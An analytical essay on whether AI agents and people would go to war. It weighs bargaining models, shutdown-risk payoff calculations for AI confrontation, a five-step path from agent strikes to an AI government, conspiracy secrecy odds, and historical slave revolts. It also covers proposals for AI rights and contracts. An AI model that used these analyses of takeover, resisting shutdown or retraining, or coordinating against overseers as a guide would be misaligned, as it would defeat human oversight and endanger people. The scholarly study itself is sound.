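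Human-like motivations would probably help more here than with poor information or shifting power. Agents attached to particular companions, or to the stored memories of copies that no longer ran, would have something to protect, and might agree to spare hospitals if people spared the archives holding those memories. Hospitals and archives would still not be equivalent, because an agent with backups can survive the loss of a building full of computers, while patients killed in a bombed hospital cannot be restored.

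A lack of focal points would make a war more destructive, but not necessarily more likely. In Fearon's model, a more destructive war widens the bargaining range. If both sides expected total war and put their losses from fighting at 0.3 each instead of 0.1, the range in the original example would grow from 0.3–0.5 to 0.1–0.7. The wider range could help prevent war if both sides see the danger in advance, but not if each expects a short, limited fight.

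### When confrontation pays for an agent

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a single AI system would gain by seizing control from the people who can switch it off. The system earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. In each period there is a probability q that people will shut it down for good. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures its patience, so that a reward in the next period is worth γ times as much as one now. If it cooperates, it can expect rewards worth:

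1 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − q))

If it confronts people, it pays a cost C and earns nothing in the first period, but is then safe for ever:

γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C

The table shows the highest cost at which confrontation is worthwhile. The first three rows use Saklakov's examples, and the last applies his formula to a smaller risk of shutdown.

| Patience (γ) | Risk of shutdown per period (q) | Highest cost worth paying |
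|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 periods' reward |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 periods' reward |
| 0.5 | 50% | None: confrontation never pays |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8 periods' reward |

A patient system has a great deal to lose from even a small risk of shutdown. The most useful number may be in the last row, where reducing the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 means a patient system would accept only about a sixth as much loss for a confrontation, even though its goals stay the same.

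In the model, a takeover always succeeds, which is a very strong assumption for a human-level agent. With the numbers in the first row, cooperation is worth about 50 and a certain victory about 99. If a failed attempt instead ended in shutdown, an agent would gain from trying only if its chance of success were better than 51 per cent, even if the attempt had no other downside. Agents with a 40 per cent chance of winning, as in the electricity example, would stay peaceful.

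Saklakov also argues that no peace is stable if the system would lose nothing by confronting people, because people would realise this and shut it down first. But people in his game can only trust the system or strike, and can't offer it better terms, such as a lower risk of shutdown. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that a similar game is too static, because real parties get more than one turn, can show that they are willing to cooperate, and care about fairness and returning favours. If agents had human-like motivations of this kind, a record of decent treatment might make them more willing to cooperate.

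In this model, empathy and conscience add to C, the agent's losses from confrontation. Saklakov represents an aligned system as one that would always lose more from confrontation than it could gain. An agent with ordinary human sympathy would fall between this system and a completely indifferent one. Human history suggests that sympathy often fails to prevent violence, particularly when the victims belong to another group.

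### Agents that still need people

Patience makes Saklakov's system more dangerous, but it has the opposite effect in Thompson (2025), *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Henry Thompson imagines an AI system so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape. It can take everything they produce, but they will then produce less later. Suppose it could seize 10 units this year and only 2 in every later year, or take 5 every year. Taking 5 every year is better for the system if it values each year's goods at more than 62.5 per cent of the previous year's. A patient system therefore leaves people enough to keep working.

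The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what happens after the AI wins. In Saklakov's model, the AI keeps earning the same reward without people, while in Thompson's it loses most of its income if it ruins them. So whether opposed interests lead to violence depends a great deal on whether agents would still need human labour.

AI agents currently depend on people to mine minerals, run chip factories, repair power lines and replace broken parts in data centres. If the agents defeated humanity now, they would soon run short of electricity and chips.

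We can include this in Fearon's model by making the prize smaller for the winner. Suppose the agents had a 90 per cent chance of winning and would lose 0.1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. If they could run everything themselves afterwards, war would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to them. If they could keep only 30 per cent of the chips and power stations working, war would be worth 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17. They would then accept a much smaller share to avoid war, even with a 90 per cent chance of winning.

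In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long this restraint will last by discussing when AI systems could keep their own population growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. She expects software to be the main limit on robots, and it is improving quickly. She also points out that automating chip factories would be very profitable. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen.

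Lee bases his doubts on how slowly machines have spread through the physical world. A sidewalk delivery robot that seemed ready to spread widely six years earlier still hasn't. Robot hands are clumsy and their joints wear out, while a human body can work for decades. Much of what chip workers know also isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

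Agents that depend on human labour have a reason not to kill the workers they need, but much less reason to respect their wishes or to protect anyone else. Thompson acknowledges that his patient ruler might be a slave-owner. Cotra and Lee both accept that AI might direct human workers through cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, but either number is a small fraction of humanity.

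Workers may have less bargaining power with AI agents than we might expect. Mohseni shows that if agents can buy what they need from any of several similar groups, each group gets no more than it would have got without a deal. Electricians in one country gain little if the agents can hire electricians in another. The owners of the only factory that can make a certain chip are in a much stronger position, but they may not use that position for everyone's benefit.

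Mohseni also works out how much agents must depend on people for both sides to gain from a deal. Suppose agents that cared nothing for people could produce 70 per cent as much without people's help as with it. They would give up at most 30 per cent of all resources to keep that help. If people needed 20 per cent to be as well off as before AI, both sides could gain from a deal.

Once the agents could produce 85 per cent as much on their own as they could with people, they would offer people at most 15 per cent. If people could also destroy a tenth of the agents' potential output in a fight, the agents would concede up to 25 per cent. This threat would win people a smaller share as the agents' economy grew, unless people's ability to do damage grew with it.

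Agents' dependence on human labour makes war less attractive to them now. As they learn to do without people, they become more likely to survive a war and profit from it. People who expect this shift in power may attack early, while agents still need their labour.

### Whether AI would bargain at all

Human-level AI agents can by definition do office work, so they can read a contract and understand a threat. Some critics think that treating conflict with AI as a bargaining problem misunderstands the danger, and they compare AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. That comparison does not suit human-level agents, but it may suit a system that is vastly more intelligent than people, or one that has gone wrong in a way that makes it ignore every offer.

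To make a deal with people, an agent must also want something they can provide. A human-like agent would want many such things, including security, company and computing time. An agent with a single task would consider only offers that helped with the task, although money and electricity would help with most tasks. People may refuse to negotiate even if the agents are willing. Few governments would find it easy to sign a treaty with software that their voters regarded as a tool.

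Unequal power is a more serious objection. Fearon's model still works when one side is much stronger, but the deals become terrible for the weaker side. If the agents had a 99 per cent chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of only 0.1 per cent of the prize by fighting, they would demand at least 98.9 per cent of it. People would accept the remaining 1.1 per cent, or even less, because fighting would be worse. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees the weaker side only what it would get if the talks failed, which could be far worse than its life before AI.

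These models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. Leaders sometimes start wars because soldiers and citizens will suffer the losses, a cause that Fearon considers very important but sets aside. A president who expected to lose nothing personally would have no reason to count most of cₕ, so would concede less to the agents. Goldstein adds that politicians might find AI a convenient scapegoat for lost jobs.

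The agents might be no more united than people are. If 99 per cent of 100 million agents accepted a settlement, a million could still reject it. People would also have to work out which agents they were dealing with, since those that signed an agreement might have no authority over the others.

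## Whether AI agents would unite against people

If no one could sign a treaty on behalf of every AI agent, no one could lead them all into a war either. That would weaken the fifth premise of the argument for conflict, which is that agents would act together against people. Without unity, some agents might still fight, but they would face other agents as well as people.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay assumes, without arguing for it, that AI agents would unite against people. In a footnote, he acknowledges that he gives no detail about how AI systems would coordinate, and suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. He compares them to a population on the eve of a civil war, whose members avoid doomed attacks on their own and wait until they see a chance to win together. He also argues that a balance of power between companies with rival AI systems would not protect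 us, because the systems might side with each other rather than with their owners. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that much of this seems to require a central body to keep an up-to-date picture of the world and turn it into plans for everyone.

Communicating by email would be the easiest part of a conspiracy among AI agents. They would also have to want the same thing, keep the plan secret and trust each other to take part. Suppose each agent that hears of a plot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it. A plot among 1,000 agents would have a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, but one among 100,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 22,000. This assumes the agents decide independently, which may be badly wrong for copies of the same model.

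### Copies of one model

A comment on *Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, a post about Hanson's views, suggests that rival AI factions may never form. The agents might all be copies of one model, or of several models that companies trained in similar ways, and so have similar values.

Copies could also predict each other, which would help with what economists call *free riding*, a problem that has defeated many human revolts. Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 100 to every agent, including those that stayed out of it. Joining brings a risk of deletion equivalent to losing 2, and in a group of N agents, each one that joins raises the chance of success by 1/N. In a group of 20, joining adds 5 percentage points, which are worth 5, so each agent gains by joining. In a group of 1,000, it adds a tenth of a point, worth only 0.1, so each agent does better by leaving the danger to others. Nobody joins,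 although each agent would have been 98 better off if all of them had.

A copy deciding whether to revolt might reason that every other copy in its position will decide as it does, so either all of them will revolt or none will. But this reasoning holds only if the copies are in the same position. A copy that has run a hospital's payroll for a year has different instructions and memories from one that writes video games, so neither can be sure what the other will do.

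People can exploit this similarity too. They could invite one copy to join a fake conspiracy, repeat the test a thousand times with small changes, and learn a good deal about how the other copies would respond. No ruler could test human rebels this way. The method fails if the agent recognises the test, but a copy that can't tell a test from a real invitation has a reason to refuse both.

Copies of an AI agent can have the same values and still want different outcomes. If each copy wants to be the most admired agent in the world, for example, the copies are rivals. Many human-like needs have this effect, since people who want security or status usually want it for themselves. Human-like motivations could therefore divide copies that would have been united by a shared impersonal goal, such as ending animal suffering. They could also unite copies, if the copies felt about each other as siblings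 do, or if each did not much mind its own deletion as long as others survived.

Copies of an AI agent can do harm together without being allies. In Johnson's experiment, identical agents kept overloading the same scarce resource. Making the same mistake at the same time is dangerous, but it does not enable agents to plan a campaign against people.

### From a strike to a government

Agents built by different companies might still share a grievance. Goldstein thinks that states will most likely keep AI systems as slaves, and that this would give the systems a powerful incentive to start a civil war. A law that let owners delete any agent at will would threaten both a tutoring agent and a share-trading agent, even though their work has little in common, if they minded being deleted.

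Goldstein describes how agents could get from there to a government of their own:

1. They strike at companies that employ AI workers.
2. They pool money for projects that benefit them all, such as research into making AI more capable.
3. They make joint decisions by combining their preferences, perhaps through online polls.
4. They fund police forces to protect ordinary agents from rogue people and rogue agents. These forces could grow until they were able to resist a small state.
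5. They tax other agents and back the taxes with force.

AI agents could use digital banking and cryptocurrency to pool funds without help from a human government, and they could use cyberattacks to punish agents that refused to cooperate. Very large AI-run corporations might gain similar power if they looked after agents' interests and grew rich enough to rival states.

The early steps toward uniting depend on what people allow. If agents went on strike, the company running them could shut them down and restart them from a version saved before the strike, which no employer can do with human workers. The strike would succeed only if the restarted agents kept deciding to strike, or if customers could not wait for service to resume. Agents would also find it hard to pool money until people allowed them to hold it.

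Agents could organize without bringing war closer. Human workers formed unions and insurance clubs, which in many countries led to shorter hours and pensions. An agent government would be a more formidable enemy than a scattered population of agents, but it could also sign an agreement and make its members keep it.

Goldstein adds that agents could fight without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war casualties, and loosely coordinated agents might disrupt a state through guerrilla warfare. He is especially concerned about states with weak institutions, where a successful revolt could create an AI state that later fought other states.

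Research on civil wars suggests that agents' opportunities to rebel would matter more than how different they are from people. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) found that ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to suffer significant civil violence after accounting for income per person. Conditions that favour insurgents, such as poverty, instability and rough terrain, mattered more. Unmonitored servers would help rebel agents as rough terrain helps insurgents. A country with a few thousand rebel agents and millions of unprotected computers might therefore be in more danger than a country full of resentful agents that was able to find and stop every copy.

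### Ties between agents and people

The argument against unity is that the developer of a useful model will sell it to banks, hospitals, shipping firms and rival governments. By the time any copy has the experience to plan a revolt, there will probably be many versions with different assignments and histories, each of which has spent years working with particular people. An agent that schedules ships in Rotterdam may get more from the harbour staff than from an unknown agent at a competing port. Such agents could well cooperate more with people than with one another. The argument is weaker if one company supplies nearly all the agents, or if training gives every version the same underlying goal.

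Hanson expects copying to drive wages very low, but he has some hope for people's safety in a world of emulations. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the website Econlib, Hanson writes that emulations may be reluctant to rob or kill people if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many emulations keep direct social ties to people.

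Suppose emulations and people owned shares in the same companies. If a court let emulations seize people's shares on the grounds that people were slow and unproductive, faster emulations could use the precedent against slower ones. Emulations that might lose their own shares next would therefore have a reason to defend people's shares, even if they did not care about people.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says this is too optimistic because very clever emulations should be able to find a way to take all of people's income. They might not have to break the law to do it. Societies have often stripped one group of its property while continuing to protect everyone else's. When the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, many lost homes and businesses, and other Americans did not conclude that their own property rights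 were worthless. Seizing one group's property frightens other owners only if they think they could be next, and AI agents would have less reason to think so because the distinction between people and software is unusually clear.

Caplan's own objection on Econlib is about time. Emulations running on fast hardware could live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the chance would be about 40 per cent per human year. That corresponds to about 100 generations:

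1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

After two years the chance would be above 60 per cent. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that the whole era might last only a year or two of human time.

The result depends almost entirely on how fast the agents live. If they lived at human speed and a generation lasted 25 years, the same 0.5 per cent risk per generation would add up to 2 per cent in a century. The calculation also assumes that every generation has the same risk, independent of what happened before. If the danger came mostly from a lasting fact, such as whether emulations were fond of people, then fifty peaceful generations would be good evidence that the fifty-first would be safe too.

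### Whether slavery would provoke revolt or prevent it

Caplan does not think emulations would ever be in a position to expropriate anyone. In a later post, he argues that a large majority would effectively be slaves. Most people would not regard them as human, so the law would not protect them. An employer could threaten a few dozen copies with death to find out how well they could work, then threaten every other copy with terrible pain if it did worse. Creators could choose docile brains to copy, and owners would breed emulations for docility as farmers breed animals, so Caplan sees "little reason to fear organized rebellion". He regards this as a great outcome for people, since he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

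Hanson doubts that terror would be an effective motivator, because threats of pain seem useful mainly for routine physical labour and nobody motivates the world's most productive people that way. Caplan answers that research on motivation mostly studies workers who can quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built the bomb quickly.

Cruelty gives slaves more reason to revolt, while terror gives them a reason not to. A simple calculation separates the two. Let F be the value of freedom to an agent, D the value of what follows a failed revolt, and S the value of carrying on as a slave. An agent that cares only about its own prospects should join a revolt if the chance of success is greater than:

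(S − D) ÷ (F − D)

The table uses invented values, with freedom worth 100.

| Treatment | Life as a slave (S) | After a failed revolt (D) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, with deletion for rebels | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Harsh, with deletion for rebels | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Harsh, with torture for rebels | 10 | −100 | 55% |
| Certain deletion in any case | 0 | 0 | Any chance at all |

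Caplan's regime, in the third row, deters revolt almost as well as mild treatment does, but only while the owners stay in control. If the owners become less vigilant, a revolt is more likely to succeed, and the agents have good reason to hate them. Mildly treated agents in the same position would have more to lose by revolting. The last row describes the default for many agents today, whose operators shut them down when a task ends. This is harmless as long as the agents do not mind being shut down.

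Owners might find it hard to supervise fast emulations. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that emulations checked once a day would experience three or four years between inspections. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner would need managers who could keep up, and these would also be emulations, with more reason to sympathise with the workers than with the owner.

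### How often captives revolted

Slave ships are a test of what happens when a large group shares an overwhelming grievance. The captives usually outnumbered the crew, and nearly all would have gained from taking the ship. SlaveVoyages' *Methodology* estimates that 41,190 voyages carried about 12.5 million people from Africa.

Historians disagree about how many of these voyages saw a revolt. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* gives 2 per cent as the most reliable estimate, while Rediker (2013), in *The African Origins of the Amistad Rebellion, 1839*, puts the figure as high as 10 per cent. The economic historian David Richardson counted 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860 and thinks that many more went unrecorded, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery*. Taylor (2009), in *If We Must Die*, examines nearly 500 revolts and finds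 that crews crushed most quickly. Captives seized about 40 ships in 300 years, according to USA Today Network's *Shipboard revolt*. The table combines these figures.

| Share of voyages with a revolt | Number of revolts | Revolts in which captives took the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Richardson's recorded cases) | 392 | 10% |
| 2% | about 820 | 5% |
| 10% | about 4,100 | 1% |

Records of successful revolts are probably incomplete too, so the figures in the last column are rough. But by any of these estimates, captives took control of the ship on only about one voyage in a thousand.

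Chains and guns explain much of this, and free riding may explain some of the rest. Marcum and Skarbek (2014) argue in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* that each captive had a reason to leave the fighting to others, because crews tortured and killed conspirators, while a victory would free even those who had not fought. According to PsyPost, they studied 5,946 voyages between 1750 and 1775 and found that revolts were more common on ships with fewer captives, as the free-riding theory predicts. If numbers alone decided the matter, we would expect more revolts on ships with more captives.

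They also argue that a common language and culture made revolt easier. Captains knew this and bought captives from different regions. Buckwalter's *Shipboard Insurrections, the British Government* reports that when the captain of the *Ferrers* filled his ship with people from one area, another captain saw danger in having "many Negroes of one Town and Language". The captives later killed the *Ferrers*' captain, and nearly eighty of them died in the battle. Ten million copies of one AI model would be more alike than the people of any town, so by the same reasoning they might unite more easily.

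In revolts that succeeded, the rebels had close ties, were weakly guarded or faced an extreme threat, and they usually had outside help. The 53 Africans on the *Amistad* had formed family-like bonds during repeated imprisonment. The ship's cook, himself a slave, told them by gestures that the crew would kill and eat them, which put them in the last row of the earlier table. Even so, they argued that night about whether to fight, and a few held back until an old man named Lubos asked whether they would rather be slaughtered or die fighting. They seized the ship, but the US Navy captured them, and they won their freedom only through a long court case with help from American abolitionists.

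The *Creole* revolt of 1841 followed a similar course. *All We Have Done, We Have Done for Freedom* (Rupprecht, 2013) describes four leaders and at least fifteen other rebels among 135 unchained captives. Their leader, Madison Washington, dealt with free riders by shouting that he would kill anyone who did not help. The rebels then sailed to the Bahamas, where Britain had abolished slavery and Black residents supported them. In both cases free people took the captives' side. Agents with a good case might also find human allies, and the dispute would then divide people as well as agents.

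Many slave revolts on land failed. A Medley of Potpourri's *Slave rebellion* (2019), a reposted encyclopedia article, gives a total of more than 250 uprisings or attempts by ten or more slaves in North America. None of them overthrew slavery there, though the Haitian revolution overthrew it in Haiti. Informers were a constant danger, and someone betrayed Gabriel Prosser's plan for a revolt in Richmond in 1800 before it could begin. Rebels also had different aims. In *From Rebellion to Revolution*, the historian Eugene Genovese distinguishes revolts that looked to a social order the rebels saw as traditionally African from later ones that aimed to abolish slavery and win a place among modern nations. AI agents in revolt might likewise differ, with some wanting only to leave and others wanting a state of their own.

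Solidarity can break down even among armed men who share a language. In 1797, British sailors took over nearly three dozen warships at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary. *Problem of Solidarity* (2018) recounts that the mutiny collapsed because of defections, without the government firing a shot, and that the authorities hanged more than two dozen ringleaders.

These precedents are a poor guide to agents in several respects. On the *Creole*, about one captive in seven took a leading part, and the leaders had to find and persuade each of the others. A rebel agent with access to enough chips could instead copy itself, and twenty doublings would turn one rebel into about a million. Slave owners who had put down several revolts could expect roughly the same odds in the next, but people could not assume this with agents, because a single escaped agent could multiply the rebel population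 overnight.

The ability to pause agents favours people, because an operator can stop a revolt on its own servers without killing anyone. It can pause the agents, spend a week considering what they want and then wake them unharmed, which no captain could do with three hundred captives. But agents would also know that a revolt has to succeed before anyone can pause them.

Slave owners could only threaten or kill a person who hated slavery, while a company could retrain a model until it no longer objected. If the retraining worked, it would remove the motive to revolt from every copy. But an agent that cared about its goals might consider losing them worse than deletion. In the formula, that lowers D, which discourages revolt if only rebels face retraining. But if every agent expects retraining whether or not it rebels, S falls too and the threat no longer deters revolt.

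### Neighbours who rarely fight

Most groups that live side by side are not master and slave. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, compared how often ethnic groups fight with how often they could. In postcolonial Africa, only about one in 2,000 pairs of neighbouring groups had an outbreak of communal violence in a typical year. News reports and much academic work make such violence seem more common because they tend to cover outbreaks rather than peace between neighbours.

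They describe two ways groups keep the peace. In the first, everyone expects a quarrel between two individuals to spread. A trader avoids cheating a customer from another group because it might start a feud between their families. In the second, which they call *in-group policing*, the customer's group does not retaliate because it expects the trader's own group to find and punish him. The trader's group can usually identify him more easily than outsiders can, and it would rather lose one cheat than have a war.

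In-group policing might work unusually well among agents. Copies of one model share a reputation, so if one blackmails a customer, people may stop trusting all of them. The others would have good reason to report it, and they could search its records in seconds. Punishment would be harder, because a fine would not deter a copy that will stop running in an hour, and deleting that copy would not remove the flaw from the rest. The practical remedy would be to correct the model, but other copies might be less willing to support that if it meant changing them too.

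Fear of a feud would work less well. It restrains both sides only if each can hurt the other, and people who can pause an agent may not worry about cheating it. Once agents could retaliate, a quarrel might spread through thousands of them before any person had read the first complaint, whereas human feuds leave time for elders and police to step in.

If the chance of an outbreak of violence is one in 2,000 a year, a single pair of groups has about a 2.5 per cent chance of one in fifty years. If people and agents formed one such pair in each of 200 countries, there would be an outbreak somewhere about once a decade. The African rate may also be too low for a new relationship. Many of those groups had been neighbours for generations and had customs for settling disputes, which people and agents would have to invent.

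### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

A broader argument for optimism is that parties with opposed goals, whether species or human groups, seldom destroy each other. More often they settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch more rodents near the monkeys. Divers swim around jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Rival criminal gangs kill each other's members but usually end up dividing the territory. Greater intelligence would make it easier for agents to destroy us, the argument goes, but also to trade with us or get what they want elsewhere.

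The weaker party has often done badly in all three kinds of relationship. Farming benefits chickens as well as farmers if we count only numbers, since more than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but few people would want to live as a broiler hen. Human indifference is safe for plankton, but it is fatal for a rainforest species when people clear its trees to plant soya. The weaker party can avoid the stronger only if it has somewhere else to go. After the British settled Tasmania in 1803, violence, disease and the loss of hunting grounds reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred within about thirty years.

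The count of peaceful relationships is also misleading, because most pairs of species either rarely meet or want different things. People and agents would share power grids, companies and cities. Cases where two parties wanted the same land are a better comparison and much less reassuring.

However, the weaker parties in these examples had nothing like the advantages people now have over AI agents. The Tasmanians could not pause the settlers, inspect their intentions or decide how many ships would arrive the following year. The comparison with colonisation applies only if people lose those powers over AI agents. Copying makes that more likely, because people could not pause or edit agents that had spread to hardware outside human control.

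Divisions among European empires did not save the peoples of the Americas either. The empires fought each other for centuries while they took over the region, and they recruited local allies as they went. Thousands of Tlaxcalans helped Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztecs in 1521, then lived under Spanish rule themselves. The comment on *Why Not Wait On AI Risk* similarly predicts that rival AI factions will each have human followers and dispose of them once the factions settle their dispute. Disunity among agents would therefore protect people only while each faction needed something from them, such as labour, electricity or legal authority, and could not get it more easily by making peace with the other agents.

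## Whether rights or design choices would lower the risk

If AI agents will leave people alone only while they gain from it, one way to lower the risk of war is to let them gain more. Agents would still have needs (premise 2 of the argument for conflict), but their disputes with people would be less likely to turn violent (premise 4). Another way is to build agents without the needs that premise 2 assumes, so that they want too little to have anything to fight over.

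### Why both sides attack

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib give the best-developed version of the first approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They argue that present law pushes people and AI towards war. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and often has a commercial reason to. For example, an agent whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The agent therefore has a reason to resist. Since the police and perhaps the army would take the owner's side, it also has a reason to regard people in general as a threat.

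They model this as a game in which people and the AI can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by people means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An attack by the AI means permanently stopping people from pursuing their goals. The table gives the AI's payoff first and people's second.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
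| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. But if people ignore the AI, it can get 5,000 by attacking, because it takes over resources that people would have used. People then get nothing, and the attack destroys the remaining 1,000. If people attack, the AI gets nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by attacking too. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would have had in peace.

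Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which reflects an assumption that attackers have the advantage. Unlike the two sides in Fearon's model, the players can't offer each other a share of the resources. Salib and Goldstein think neither side could trust such an offer, which is the commitment problem again. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects deletion.

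### Why a right to exist may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to forbid owners to delete agents or change their goals. Owners could still make the agents work for them nearly all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. The payoffs then become:

| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

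An exploited AI gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Neither side gains by changing course, so there is no war. But people are safe only while they exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

This peace is also fragile. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent gained only 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the AI obedient, people would have to let it have at least 1,000 of that, and would keep at most 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, and it would attack. People also give something up for as long as they honour such rights, which gives the AI a reason to doubt that the rights will last.

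### How contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI agents make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If both sides keep the bargain, each gets a payoff of 3. If one side cheats and there is no court, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Neither side will risk that, so they make no deal and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, cheating leaves both sides with 2, so each does better by keeping the bargain.

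Without property rights, an AI's owner could take the computing time the AI had earned. The right to sue stops people from threatening to destroy an AI to get a better price from it. But a contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a successful attack there would be no court to enforce it. Peace has to come from the value of the ordinary deals that a war would end.

A deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack is worth.

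An agent that expects people to attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their game has become a *stag hunt*, in which each side does best by trading if the other trades and by attacking if the other attacks. If trade would bring each side a total of V, trading is the better choice when the probability that the other side will trade is greater than:

1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

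| Deals expected | Total from trade (V) | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

With 1,667 deals, even a 1 in 500 suspicion of the other side is enough to start a war. The proposal therefore works well only if both sides expect a long and profitable future together. Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights early, while agents are still too weak to be dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would be good evidence that they meant to trade.

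Impatience is a bigger problem than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave it out of their model and suggest that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each deal is worth δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3 ÷ (1 − δ). That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, trade can last if the two sides discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year. With one deal a week, the limit is about 3 per cent.

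The two sides must also not know when trade will end. If they knew which deal would be the last, each would gain by attacking before it. Expecting this, each would gain by attacking even earlier, and so on back to the first deal.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has reduced violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but none of these groups could multiply overnight or expected to stop needing the other's labour, as AI agents might.

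### When trade stops protecting people

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to sell long after AI becomes better at every job, depending on which resource limits the agents. If the agents are short of chips, they might pay people to repair servers rather than use chips to control repair robots. People don't need AI chips to live, so the agents could pay them with less scarce things, such as electricity or medicines. But if the agents are short of electricity, keeping people alive uses some of the electricity they need. Salib and Goldstein accept that the agents would then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Both chips and power limit AI today, so nobody can rely on chips being the main limit.

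Property rights could also let agents slowly buy up the land and energy that people depend on, without breaking any contract. Salib and Goldstein would deny agents a right to copy themselves, which would slow this down, but a fixed number of patient agents could still save more than people do.

Wealth could also make agents more dangerous. An agent that would have lost a war this year might spend ten years buying computing power and then win one. Salib and Goldstein reply that agents able to threaten people would attack anyway if they had no rights, so at worst rights delay the war. That reply depends on the accuracy of their game-theoretic model. Suppose that without rights the chance of war is 10 per cent and people would lose half the time, which makes their chance of defeat 5 per cent. If rights delayed any war until people were certain to lose it, rights would be worth granting only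 if they cut the chance of war by more than half.

Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Agents would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would have no general right to privacy and might have to record what they used their computing power for. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped an agent gain power, since many violations would do no immediate harm. Fines could deter agents that own property, because those agents have something to lose. People could also make war more damaging to agents by preparing to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, though a false alarm could then do great damage.

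A court has to identify an agent before it can fine it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home's internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and one of the many agents connects the house to a defence contractor's network. No one can tell which agent did it, and some of the agents no longer exist.

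Their solution is the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property and make contracts, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate identifying the company, so that courts could trace the action to a human owner. The agents in charge would have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's money. This is a more modest change than giving each agent rights, and it would divide agents into competing firms, which would weaken premise 5. But the owners might struggle to control companies whose decisions they could not understand.

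### More players

A two-player game leaves out conflicts within each side. Salib and Goldstein note that a company gets most of the benefit when it shuts down a troublesome agent, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company might therefore take a risk that people as a whole would refuse. Saklakov suggests that two hostile AI systems might either join forces against people or compete with each other, but does not extend his mathematics to such cases.

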